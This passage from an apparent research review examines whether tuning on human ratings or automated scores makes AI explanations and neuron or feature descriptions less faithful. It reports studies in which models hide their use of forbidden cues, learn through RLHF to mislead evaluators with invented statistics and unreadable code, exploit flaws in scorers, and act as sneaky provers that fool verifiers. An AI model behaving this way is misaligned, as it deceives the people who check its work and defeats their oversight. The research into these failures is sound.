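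This is consistent with the near-zero correlation, because explanations can be informative on average even if people can't tell which ones are more faithful. Preference tuning depends on people being able to tell. Mayne and colleagues collected no human ratings, but they found explanations that a rater would probably approve of and that misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve. Across models, 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors.

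Part of the study suggests that much of an explanation's predictive value comes from its plausibility. The researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The replacement had no access to the original model's reasoning, yet NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. Mayne and colleagues emphasize the drop, which they take as evidence that a model's explanations draw on information about itself that other models lack. But roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained after the swap. Models often answer for the reasons one would expect, so a sensible guess about those reasons is usually informative. Raters who reward sensible guesses would do little harm in such cases, but more when a model has an unexpected reason, and those are the cases that make people want to inspect activations.

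Ordinary tuning may not make explanations less faithful. A comparison of checkpoints of one model, Olmo 3, by Mayne and colleagues suggests that faithfulness may increase during post-training, when developers usually apply preference tuning. But post-training changes many things at once, so this is weak evidence about the effect of ratings.

Explanations may help people predict a model's answers much less than they help language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be chance with about 700 predictions in each condition. Strong language models acting as judges gained about 15 percentage points in accuracy and weak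 ones about 30, averaged over explanations from three models.

The participants' written reasons show how an explanation can make people confident in wrong predictions. Some people did better when the explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question. Others abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail. One participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. If people rate an explanation by how well they feel they understand the model, their ratings will reflect that confidence.

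### Preference and performance

Researchers who study decision aids have compared which aids people like with how well people perform when using them. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave a recommendation, along with either a list of the main ingredients it had recognized or four photographs of meals it had identified as similar. People trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they caught more of the AI's errors with the photographs of similar meals.

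Preference and usefulness were negatively related here, a stronger result than Chen and colleagues found. But the study compared only two formats on one task, and it measured usefulness rather than faithfulness, since both formats came from a simulation and neither described a real model's reasoning. Still, a developer who tuned on these preferences would have ended up with the format that hid more errors.

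The same study also raises a problem for tests of simulatability. In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked 183 people to predict the AI's decision instead of making their own. These participants preferred and trusted the photographs, the reverse of the result above. Predicting a model's decision forces people to study its explanations, whereas people making their own decisions may only glance at them. Ratings therefore depend on the raters' task, and a preference dataset from one task may poorly predict preferences in another.

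Buçinca and colleagues describe earlier work in which people more directly favored unfaithful explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave people either misleading explanations of a biased model or truthful ones that revealed the bias. People trusted the model almost ten times more with the misleading explanations. The researchers built those explanations to mislead, so the result shows that ratings can reward unfaithfulness, but it doesn't show how often raters would face a choice between misleading and truthful explanations from ordinary explainers. People were also rating their trust in the model, which a truthful explanation of a bad model should lower. A developer who asks raters whether an explanation makes them trust the model would penalize explainers for reporting faults.

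*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found a similar problem on three datasets where the AI was about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the AI's help than alone, but adding explanations didn't improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

### Ratings of neuron descriptions

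People have rated descriptions of neurons, mostly in image models. In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), crowd workers saw the ten images that most strongly activated a neuron and rated on a five-point scale whether a description matched them. Three workers rated each neuron, for up to 200 neurons per layer. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes rating descriptions against highly activating inputs as perhaps the most common way to evaluate them.

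These raters see real evidence, but only images that strongly activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron responds to Dalmatians and no other dogs, and its description is "dogs". All ten images match, so the raters approve, although most pictures of dogs would not activate the neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, note that this procedure measures only recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the description. "Animals" would score as well as "Dalmatians", and a broad description is safer because any single image is unlikely to contradict it. Tuning on such ratings could therefore make descriptions vaguer. In the awards ceremony example, raters who saw only the explanations favoured vivid detail instead, so the kind of unfaithfulness that ratings encourage depends on which evidence the raters see.

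Oikarinen and colleagues showed workers 15 images at a time and asked them to mark those that contained the thing described, instead of asking whether the description suited a neuron. The researchers then computed the correlation between these marks and the neuron's activations. They chose images from across the whole range of activation and corrected for that choice. This method follows Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against having humans judge faithfulness, because the workers only report what is in a picture. Workers still made mistakes on about 13% of images in a test with known answers, and the researchers allowed for such errors when combining the marks.

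The study covered 1,000 neuron-description pairs from five methods. The best method, which picks a single concept from a fixed list, had an average correlation of 0.19. Two methods that use large language models to write richer descriptions averaged 0.12, no better than most of the simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues found that the language models sometimes wrote very accurate and complex descriptions, but their quality varied more. The descriptions were also often too specific, because these methods look only at the strongest activations. The richer descriptions were therefore no more faithful by this measure. We don't know whether people would have preferred them, since nobody asked people to rate the same pairs.

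### Activation explainers tested by experiment

Researchers have also run a prediction test on activation oracles, NLAs and labeled SAE features, the tools at issue here. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system called CHIVE that looks for odd behavior in a model's responses to real prompts and investigates the cause by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong output range for a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names caused the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the investigating agent changed them to `a` and `b`.

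The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a specific edit would change a specific behavior. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. A predictor, itself a language model, then read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of the three tools up to five times. The scores below, for 1,294 claims about Gemma, are the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more probable than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

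| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA and the SAE features made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result held for a second target model and for different numbers of tool calls. The tools' outputs usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but both were already visible in the conversation. A judge model found an NLA explanation stating that this part of the prompt caused the behavior for only 3 of 479 true claims.

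The explanations affected the predictors' answers, sometimes for the worse. In one conversation, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool, and when the researchers changed the default, the behavior vanished. NLA explanations at that point instead described the model as generating examples of famous streamers, which is very plausible because xQc is one. The probability Opus gave to the correct answer fell from 0.56 before it consulted the NLA to 0.32 afterwards. The explanation misled Opus because it was plausible, and a human rater would probably have approved it for the same reason.

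CHIVE is also relevant to the worry that raters would reject true claims because they look strange. In the earlier example, Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian because of half-translated training data. Karvonen and colleagues described this behavior to older Claude models and asked for likely causes. Opus 4.1 included the correct cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. Raters who know how developers train models might therefore accept more strange but true claims than casual readers would.

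CHIVE tests whether explanations predict the effects of changing a prompt, but an explanation could describe an activation accurately without predicting those effects. In their summary for Anthropic, Karvonen and colleagues note that the company often uses activation explainers for claims about what a model believed, such as whether it knew it was concealing something. Such claims often suggest a cause, which is often hard to isolate in an experiment. The researchers still think the tools can be valuable in these cases, but advise treating causal claims based on them as suggestive only.

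In a further experiment, models were trained to write open-ended explanations of their own behavior by imitating explanations from CHIVE's investigations. The trained models' explanations helped weak language models predict the outcome of edits to the prompt. Stronger language models did worse with the explanations, which contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. The training used no human ratings, but raters without the experimental results would have trouble marking down explanations like these.

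## Automated scores for descriptions of neurons and features

Developers who don't trust human ratings can train an explainer on an automated score instead. Such scores exist mainly for descriptions of neurons and SAE features, because a program can test a claim like "this feature responds to legal clauses" on any amount of text. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) group the scores into those that test whether a description predicts the feature's activations, those that test how well it matches the texts that activate the feature, and those that test whether it predicts what the model writes when researchers amplify the feature. Feldhus and Kopf consider the tests on output the most rigorous because they look for cause and effect.

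### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation scoring and applied it to GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 described each neuron from the passages that activate it most and then played the simulator: it read only the description and some new text, and predicted how active the neuron would be at each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $\hat a_t$ and the real activations $a_t$ over all tokens in the scoring texts:

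$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample may contain almost no activations to predict. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that Bills and colleagues therefore also used top-and-random sets, which mix the passages that activate the neuron most with random passages. OpenAI reported in its announcement that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description scoring at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting.

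A good correlation doesn't prove that a description captures what the neuron does for the rest of the network. Bills and colleagues had a stricter test for that, called ablation scoring, which swaps the neuron's real activations for the simulated ones while the model is running:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{simulated}}}{D_{\text{average}}}$$

$D_{\text{simulated}}$ is how far the model's next-token predictions move from normal after the swap, and $D_{\text{average}}$ is how far they move if the neuron is fixed at its average value. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation instead, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

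### Detection, fuzzing and generation

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced the numerical prediction with a yes/no question. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so they argue that a description should above all separate the texts that activate it from those that don't. In detection, a scoring model uses the description to predict whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scoring model decides whether they are the ones the description refers to. A description that identifies the right words but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection. Both methods cost at most a fifth as much as the cheapest form of simulation.

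Generation-based scores measure how strongly a feature activates on texts written to fit its description, usually compared with unrelated texts. He and colleagues turned scores of this kind into preference pairs. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method by Singh and colleagues that writes descriptions and scores them this way. Singh and colleagues tested it on artificial text detectors with a known purpose, and it recovered the purpose in 88% of cases.

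### One feature, three descriptions

EleutherAI, a research group that includes several of these researchers, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Describing this feature as "the word *stop*" is too broad, and describing it as "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow.

Suppose that the feature is active 100 times in a million tokens, 60 times after "don't" and 40 times after "won't", and that "stop" occurs another 300 times without activating it. To keep the arithmetic simple, let activation be all or nothing and let the scoring model apply every description perfectly. For a feature this rare, the correlation is then almost exactly

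$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

Here precision is the share of tokens fitting the description that also activate the feature, and recall is again the share of activating tokens that fit the description. The broad description has recall 1 and precision 100/400, so it scores 0.50. The narrow one has precision 1 and recall 0.6, so it scores 0.77.

A top-and-random set might have ten passages of 64 tokens each. Five passages activate the feature, three after "don't" and two after "won't". The other five are random, and each has less than a 3% chance of containing "stop". If none does, the broad description makes no mistakes and scores 1.00, while the narrow one still scores 0.77.

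| Description | Simulation, ordinary text | Simulation, top-and-random | Detection, random negatives | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 25% |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 0.77 | 0.77 | 80% | 100% |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

The detection column gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating passages the scoring model accepts and the share of other passages it rejects. The generation column gives the share of generated texts that activate the feature, assuming they use "stop" in the same mix of contexts as ordinary text. Only simulation on ordinary text scores both flawed descriptions below the correct one. Detection could do the same if the developer chose negative passages that contain "stop" but don't activate the feature, because the broad description would then score 50%, no better than guessing.

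*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests whether 18 metrics penalize descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. The researchers started with correct labels for which inputs contain a concept. They then either deleted half of the labels at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow, or doubled their number by adding false ones, to imitate one that is too broad. A reliable metric should give a lower score in both cases. Only five did so consistently: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. When the researchers added false labels, correlation fell for over 99% of neurons on ordinary samples but for only 60% on top-and-random samples. Generation-based scores had the opposite weakness and favored descriptions that were too narrow.

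The same paper also compares the metrics on neurons with a known function, such as those in a classifier's final layer. It scores each metric on how well that metric ranks correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, and its top-and-random version scored 0.66.

### Scoring the effect on output

Some features are easier to describe by what they make the model write than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that leads the model to produce words related to reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. For such features they propose intervention scoring, in which the target model writes one text normally and another with the feature amplified. The score is how much more probable the description is under the scoring model after the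 second text than after the first. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. An explainer rewarded only for predicting which texts activate a feature would therefore have little chance of describing these features well.

Feldhus and Kopf expect combinations of input and output scores to become standard, and cite Gur-Arieh et al. (2025) as an example. He et al. also use both kinds. For the output score, they hold the feature at a high value while the model writes, do the same for two random features, and ask a judge model which of the three sets of texts fits the description. A judge that guessed at random would be right a third of the time. Vague descriptions pass this test fairly easily, because two random features will seldom steer the model towards a similar topic. For example, "words about people's standing" would probably be enough for the judge to pick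 out the reputation feature.

### Do people prefer descriptions with higher scores?

Bills and colleagues worried that a description might help the simulator in a way that means nothing to a human reader. They checked and, according to Atkinson and Feucht, found that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores. This suggests a positive covariance between ratings and simulation scores, so tuning on ratings would at first raise the scores. But Feldhus and Kopf list this work among studies that show raters highly activating examples, and similar passages dominate a top-and-random set. The description "the word *stop*" would therefore get both high ratings and a high score, and could still be wrong.

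Paulo and colleagues measured how well automated scores agree with human ratings of descriptions of SAE features. People rated how well 81 descriptions fitted particular passages, 700 in all, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens). Averaged by feature, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. Two scores that take less compute had much lower correlations. The correlation was 0.34 for a score based on the probability that a language model assigns to each passage given the description, and 0.32 for one based on the similarity between passage and description.

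These correlations are far higher than the 0.012 between plausibility ratings and precision in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. One likely reason is that the raters here could check each description against the relevant text. But Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions of different features, so much of the correlation may arise because some features are easier to describe than others. We also can't infer from it which of two descriptions of the same feature people would choose.

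Experts may also value things that the scores leave out. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports a manual check of descriptions of 50 features from a Gemma 2 SAE, in which 38% were judged to have failed. Some were too broad or too narrow, some were factually wrong, and some described input patterns when the feature was about output. Others were correct but unreadable. The researchers then built an agent that could test hypotheses and revise its descriptions, but it only matched the scores of Delphi, EleutherAI's standard pipeline. Human experts with a full set of tools scored lower than both. The experts may have been worse at describing features, or the scores may have given them no credit for avoiding the faults found in the manual check.

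None of the scores measures readability. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't account for length, although they think shorter descriptions are generally more useful. They also found that descriptions written from only the strongest examples were more concise and better at excluding passages that don't activate the feature, but missed more of the weaker activations.

### High scores for poor descriptions

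Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, re-evaluated GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. They first treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts that refer to some concept, and on no others. They then treated it as a claim that the neuron carries the concept through the model's computation, and tested this by intervening on the neuron. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates and little or no causal effect. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* attributes the gap between these results and the original scores to top-and-random sampling.

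A high score also doesn't mean that a feature reflects anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing. In many settings, especially with the larger models, descriptions of features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. A control in which each token got a new random vector every time it appeared scored near chance.

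The random networks had learned nothing about language, but every token still had its own fixed vector, so an SAE could find features that respond to a single token. Such features are easy to describe. The trained models also had more abstract features in their later layers, but the average score didn't reflect this difference. Bills and colleagues had already found that scores depend heavily on what the explainer has to describe. When they searched one layer of GPT-2 XL for directions that were easy to describe, the average top-and-random score was 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

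A description of a single-token feature can be perfectly faithful to the feature, but some that Heap and colleagues print are not. One feature in a randomized network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but Llama described it as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. A reader who didn't see the examples would have no reason to doubt that description, and might find it more interesting than an accurate one.

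*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines how high a score is possible without reading the description. Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features, stores the results of fuzzing tests. The code that builds these tests puts more marks on passages that don't activate the feature than on those that do (an average of 3.6 versus 1.9 for GPT-2). A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number on the non-activating passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. On 500 new features, a rule without that information scored 0.902, and the language models scored 0.844.

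The language models do not seem to have relied on this flaw. When Chen gave both kinds of passage similar marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score of the one original scoring model that Chen could rerun barely changed. Chen therefore claims only that the level of a score is weak evidence about the description, not that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. The test sets for simulation have a similar problem. On OpenAI's test set, predicting the same high activation for every token in the five top passages gave a correlation of 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4 with the descriptions. Simulation can still measure a description if the test set avoids this problem. On new passages cut at random positions, a commercial scoring model reached 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

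Scores also depend on choices unrelated to what a description claims. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the test passages, the random sample, the wording of the descriptions and the model that wrote them. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. When they only paraphrased the descriptions, these differences accounted for 86% of the variation in simulation scores in Pythia-160M and 93% in Apertus-8B, but only 24% and 27% of the variation in fuzzing scores.

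The choice of random sample mattered most for simulation and for purity. For purity, van der Ben and colleagues found that it accounted for 67% of the variance in one model and 62% in the other. Purity is one of the scores in FADE, an evaluation framework by Puri and colleagues (2025) that aims to separate different kinds of error. To measure purity, a scoring model judges how well natural passages fit the description. The score is high if the feature activates most strongly on the passages that fit. FADE combines purity with another input-based score, responsiveness, and with a steering test.

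### Training on the scores

Feldhus and Kopf cite Bills and colleagues for the observation that language models often write descriptions that are too broad. Suppose, then, that an explainer gives the broad description of the "stop" feature 80% of the time, and the narrow and the correct ones 10% each. Take the scores from the table above as rewards and apply the exact solution for preference tuning at $\beta = 0.1$:

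| Reward | Correct | Too broad | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Simulation, top-and-random | 11% | 88% | 1% |
| Detection, random negatives | 11% | 88% | 1% |
| Generation | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Simulation, ordinary text | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| Top-and-random simulation plus generation | 90% | 0% | 9% |

Tuning an explainer on top-and-random simulation or easy detection scores removes overly narrow descriptions but leaves the explainer as vague as before. Tuning on generation scores removes overly broad descriptions, but these scores can't distinguish a correct description from an overly narrow one. Summing two scores with opposite weaknesses works far better than using either alone, and it avoids simulating activations on huge amounts of ordinary text. None of these scores would train the explainer to describe a feature's effect on output, so that would require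 another score.

Real scoring models make mistakes, and an explainer can learn to exploit them. Sampling luck is easier to deal with, since a developer can test both descriptions in a preference pair on the same passages, but scores can still depend on wording. If two paraphrases get different fuzzing scores, tuning will favor the higher-scoring phrasing, whether or not its content is better. An explainer trained on tests like Neuronpedia's might learn to write "passages with few marked words", which would help a scoring model that took it literally but would be useless as a description of the feature. Matching the marks, as Chen did, would remove that incentive.

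Training an explainer on the score would also make the hidden codes that worried Bills and colleagues more likely. They checked descriptions that GPT-4 had written from a prompt, without training on the score. Because the score rewards predicting activations and not readability, strong training on it could make an explainer more faithful but less readable, the opposite of the usual fear about human ratings. A KL penalty would limit this.

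Developers would have to change most of these scores to use them on activation oracles or NLAs. A neuron or feature responds to many texts, so a program can check a description of it against new examples. An oracle or NLA usually describes the activation at one position in one text, and that exact activation may never occur again. A simulator therefore has no series of activations to predict, which is one reason to score an NLA by reconstruction instead.

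## Experiments that tune explanations on ratings

A correlation measured before tuning can only predict what tuning would do. In a few experiments, researchers have trained a language model on ratings, or on a substitute for them, and then measured the accuracy of what it wrote. In most of these experiments, the model explains or justifies its own answers. None involves activations, so they apply to activation explainers only by analogy.

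### Explanations that hide a cue

The closest analogy comes from Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B information that would help it answer and told it not to use the information. In the Math Book task, the model solves a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes worked solutions, one of them to the same problem, and an instruction not to use them. In BiasQA, the model chooses a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence about, say, a toolmaker, and is told not to rely on stereotypes about professions. In both tasks, it writes out its reasoning before answering.

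The researchers ran each prompt again without the cue to test whether it had affected the answer. They replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". An explanation counts as unfaithful if the model gives the cued answer (the correct option or the stereotypical pronoun) only when the cue is present, and the explanation doesn't mention the cue. This proxy for faithfulness will sometimes be wrong, because changing a prompt can change an answer for unrelated reasons.

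The preferences came from two public reward models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 27 billion. Llama wrote ten responses to each training prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a DPO pair. A reward model receives only the prompt and the response, so it can estimate whether the answer is right and whether the explanation discloses using the solution, but it can't determine whether the solution changed the answer. Ferreira and colleagues tested the larger reward model's preferences on prepared responses to 200 problems. When the prompt forbade using the solutions, correct responses that disclosed using them lost points, while those that didn't mention them kept their high scores. In terms of the covariance condition, reward and disclosure were negatively related.

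The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations before and after tuning. "Single" refers to the model's most probable response, and "majority" to what at least 9 of 16 sampled responses did.

| | Math Book, single | Math Book, majority | BiasQA, single | BiasQA, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.4 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 12.7 |
| DPO, 8B reward model | 28.3 | 35.8 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
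| The same, with broad attribution | 25.2 | 33.5 | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| The same, with narrow attribution | 22.0 | 29.9 | 12.4 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 27B reward model | 24.8 | 39.0 | 20.0 | 26.0 |
| The same, with broad attribution | 29.1 | 34.6 | 10.5 | 11.1 |
| The same, with narrow attribution | 25.6 | 34.3 | 12.1 | 15.2 |

Ordinary DPO raised the figure in six of eight comparisons, though one of those increases was a single problem. The largest increases were 29 of the 254 algebra problems and 42 of the 315 sentences, both with the 27B reward model and majority voting. Training isn't necessary for the effect. When the researchers left Llama unchanged and kept the response that the reward model scored highest, unfaithful explanations became more common as the number of candidates grew.

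In the Math Book task, the model rarely acknowledged the solutions in its prompt even before tuning, so tuning had little room to make it more secretive. Single responses acknowledged them 1.6% of the time before tuning and 2.4% or 3.5% afterwards. But the model cheated more after tuning by relying more on the solutions. With majority voting, having the solution in the prompt raised accuracy from 54% to 80% before tuning, and from 54% to 93% after tuning with the 27B reward model. Tuning an activation explainer can't make the target model cheat more, because the explainer is a separate model and tuning it doesn't change the target's behavior.

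There is less evidence that the explanations themselves got worse. On BiasQA, the share of single responses that acknowledged stereotyping fell from 26% to 12% with the 8B reward model, but the share of unfaithful explanations stayed at 13.7%. With the 27B model, acknowledgments hardly changed. The language model that detected acknowledgments was also unreliable on this task, and most of its errors were false positives.

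The reward model's ranking is more relevant to activation explainers than the final percentages. The reward model penalized a truthful admission because of the conduct it admitted to. Human raters could do the same with activation explanations, for instance by marking down a report that the target model had cheated. A developer can guard against this by asking raters to judge the report and not the conduct it describes, but can't give that instruction to a general-purpose reward model.

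Ferreira and colleagues propose giving the reward model causal evidence. During training, they compared the answers with and without the cue. Depending on the result, they added a sentence to the response before scoring it, written as if by the model, saying that it had used the solutions or relied on a stereotype. The broad rule added this sentence whenever the answers differed, while the narrow rule added it only if the model gave the cued answer with the cue and a different answer without it. Unfaithful explanations were less common than under ordinary DPO in 14 of 16 comparisons. Their rate usually fell below its level before tuning on BiasQA, but usually stayed above that level on Math Book.

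This result is limited because the same comparison of answers supplied both the training signal and the final measure, so we don't know whether a different test of faithfulness would show the same gain. The confession also lowers a response's score for using the cue, and part of the improvement came from the model giving fewer stereotypical answers, which fell from 73% to 62% or 64% with majority voting and the 27B reward model. With an activation explainer, causal evidence would have to lower the score of any explanation it contradicts.

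### Persuasive answers, and a dispute about why

People contributed to that experiment only indirectly, through the data used to train the reward models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited human evaluators to judge a model's output before and after RLHF.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model picked one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers trained one version with a reward model fitted to human judgments of such arguments, and another with a general reward model fitted to the preferences of chatbot users. The other task was to write Python programs for problems from APPS, which have 34 unit tests each on average. A pilot study had found that people check programs with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two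 easiest tests.

For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. For the programs, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes and could run the code. Participants didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and they earned more money for correct judgments.

| | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
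|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The arguments for wrong answers became more convincing, with invented statistics, quotations taken out of context and fewer self-contradictions. The programs became harder to read. Wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators gave up on following the logic and relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. Since approval rose even as the programs became less readable, developers can't assume that tuning on ratings will produce readable explanations.

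The last column of the table also shows a weakness in the worked example from the theory section, which assumed that raters' chance of catching a false claim stays fixed. In that example, tuning increased false claims if raters caught fewer than half of them. In the table, the share of wrong answers that evaluators declined to approve fell from 59% to 35% with the task-specific reward, and from 53% to 30% with the general one. If tuning lowers the catch rate, raters who catch more than half of false claims at the start may catch fewer than half later.

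However, the size of these effects is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that neither reward model for the questions ever received the story. The model being trained got only the beginning, cut so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, by GPT-4o's estimate. On those questions, neither the model nor its judge could know the answer, so training could improve only the model's persuasiveness. When they reran the original training, the model settled on answering "A" or "B" nearly every time.

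Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer Llama, and step-by-step reasoning, and gave the full story to both the trained model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They didn't rerun the human study or the task-specific version. In the programming task, they found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs.

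Wen and colleagues said that the reward models' limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators also lack the time to check everything. That is reasonable to study, but the experiment then supports only the narrower claim that optimizing for a judge without access to the facts produces more convincing errors, not the claim that ordinary RLHF makes chatbots misleading. The flat accuracy on the questions isn't reassuring either, because the model started at about 52% on a choice between two answers, where guessing would get 50%, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

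### Training for a checker

Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the model only for true correctness. Correctness rose, and evaluators were misled much less. But the model's arguments on the questions became generally unconvincing, and many evaluators marked themselves unsure. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier started from the same problem in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math with a reward for correct final answers. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimized ones.

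The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, in the main experiment about a thousandth of its size in training compute. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then plays one of two roles. As a helpful prover it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and as a sneaky prover it tries to write incorrect ones that the verifier accepts. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so the same trick seldom works twice. If $V'$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the batch, the prover's reward is

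$$R = \begin{cases} c\,h\,V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is $+1$ for a correct solution and $-1$ for an incorrect one, and $h$ is $+1$ in the helpful role and $-1$ in the sneaky role. A helpful prover therefore loses most by being wrong and convincing, which is precisely what plain ratings would reward.

After several rounds of training, people given 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work as accurately as the starting model's. But the helpful prover's own accuracy had risen only about half as much as that of the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax.

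They also ran a version closer to tuning on ratings, in which they dropped the correctness term and rewarded the prover only with the verifier's score. In each round they trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%, then retrained the verifier on the results. The prover generally took longer to reach that point in later rounds, and the larger verifiers soon became robust enough that it couldn't exploit them in the time allowed. But in a small and admittedly flawed pilot, people judged the solutions no more accurately in later rounds. The prover could fool the verifier at first even though the verifier had received the whole problem and solution, which was everything it needed to check the work.

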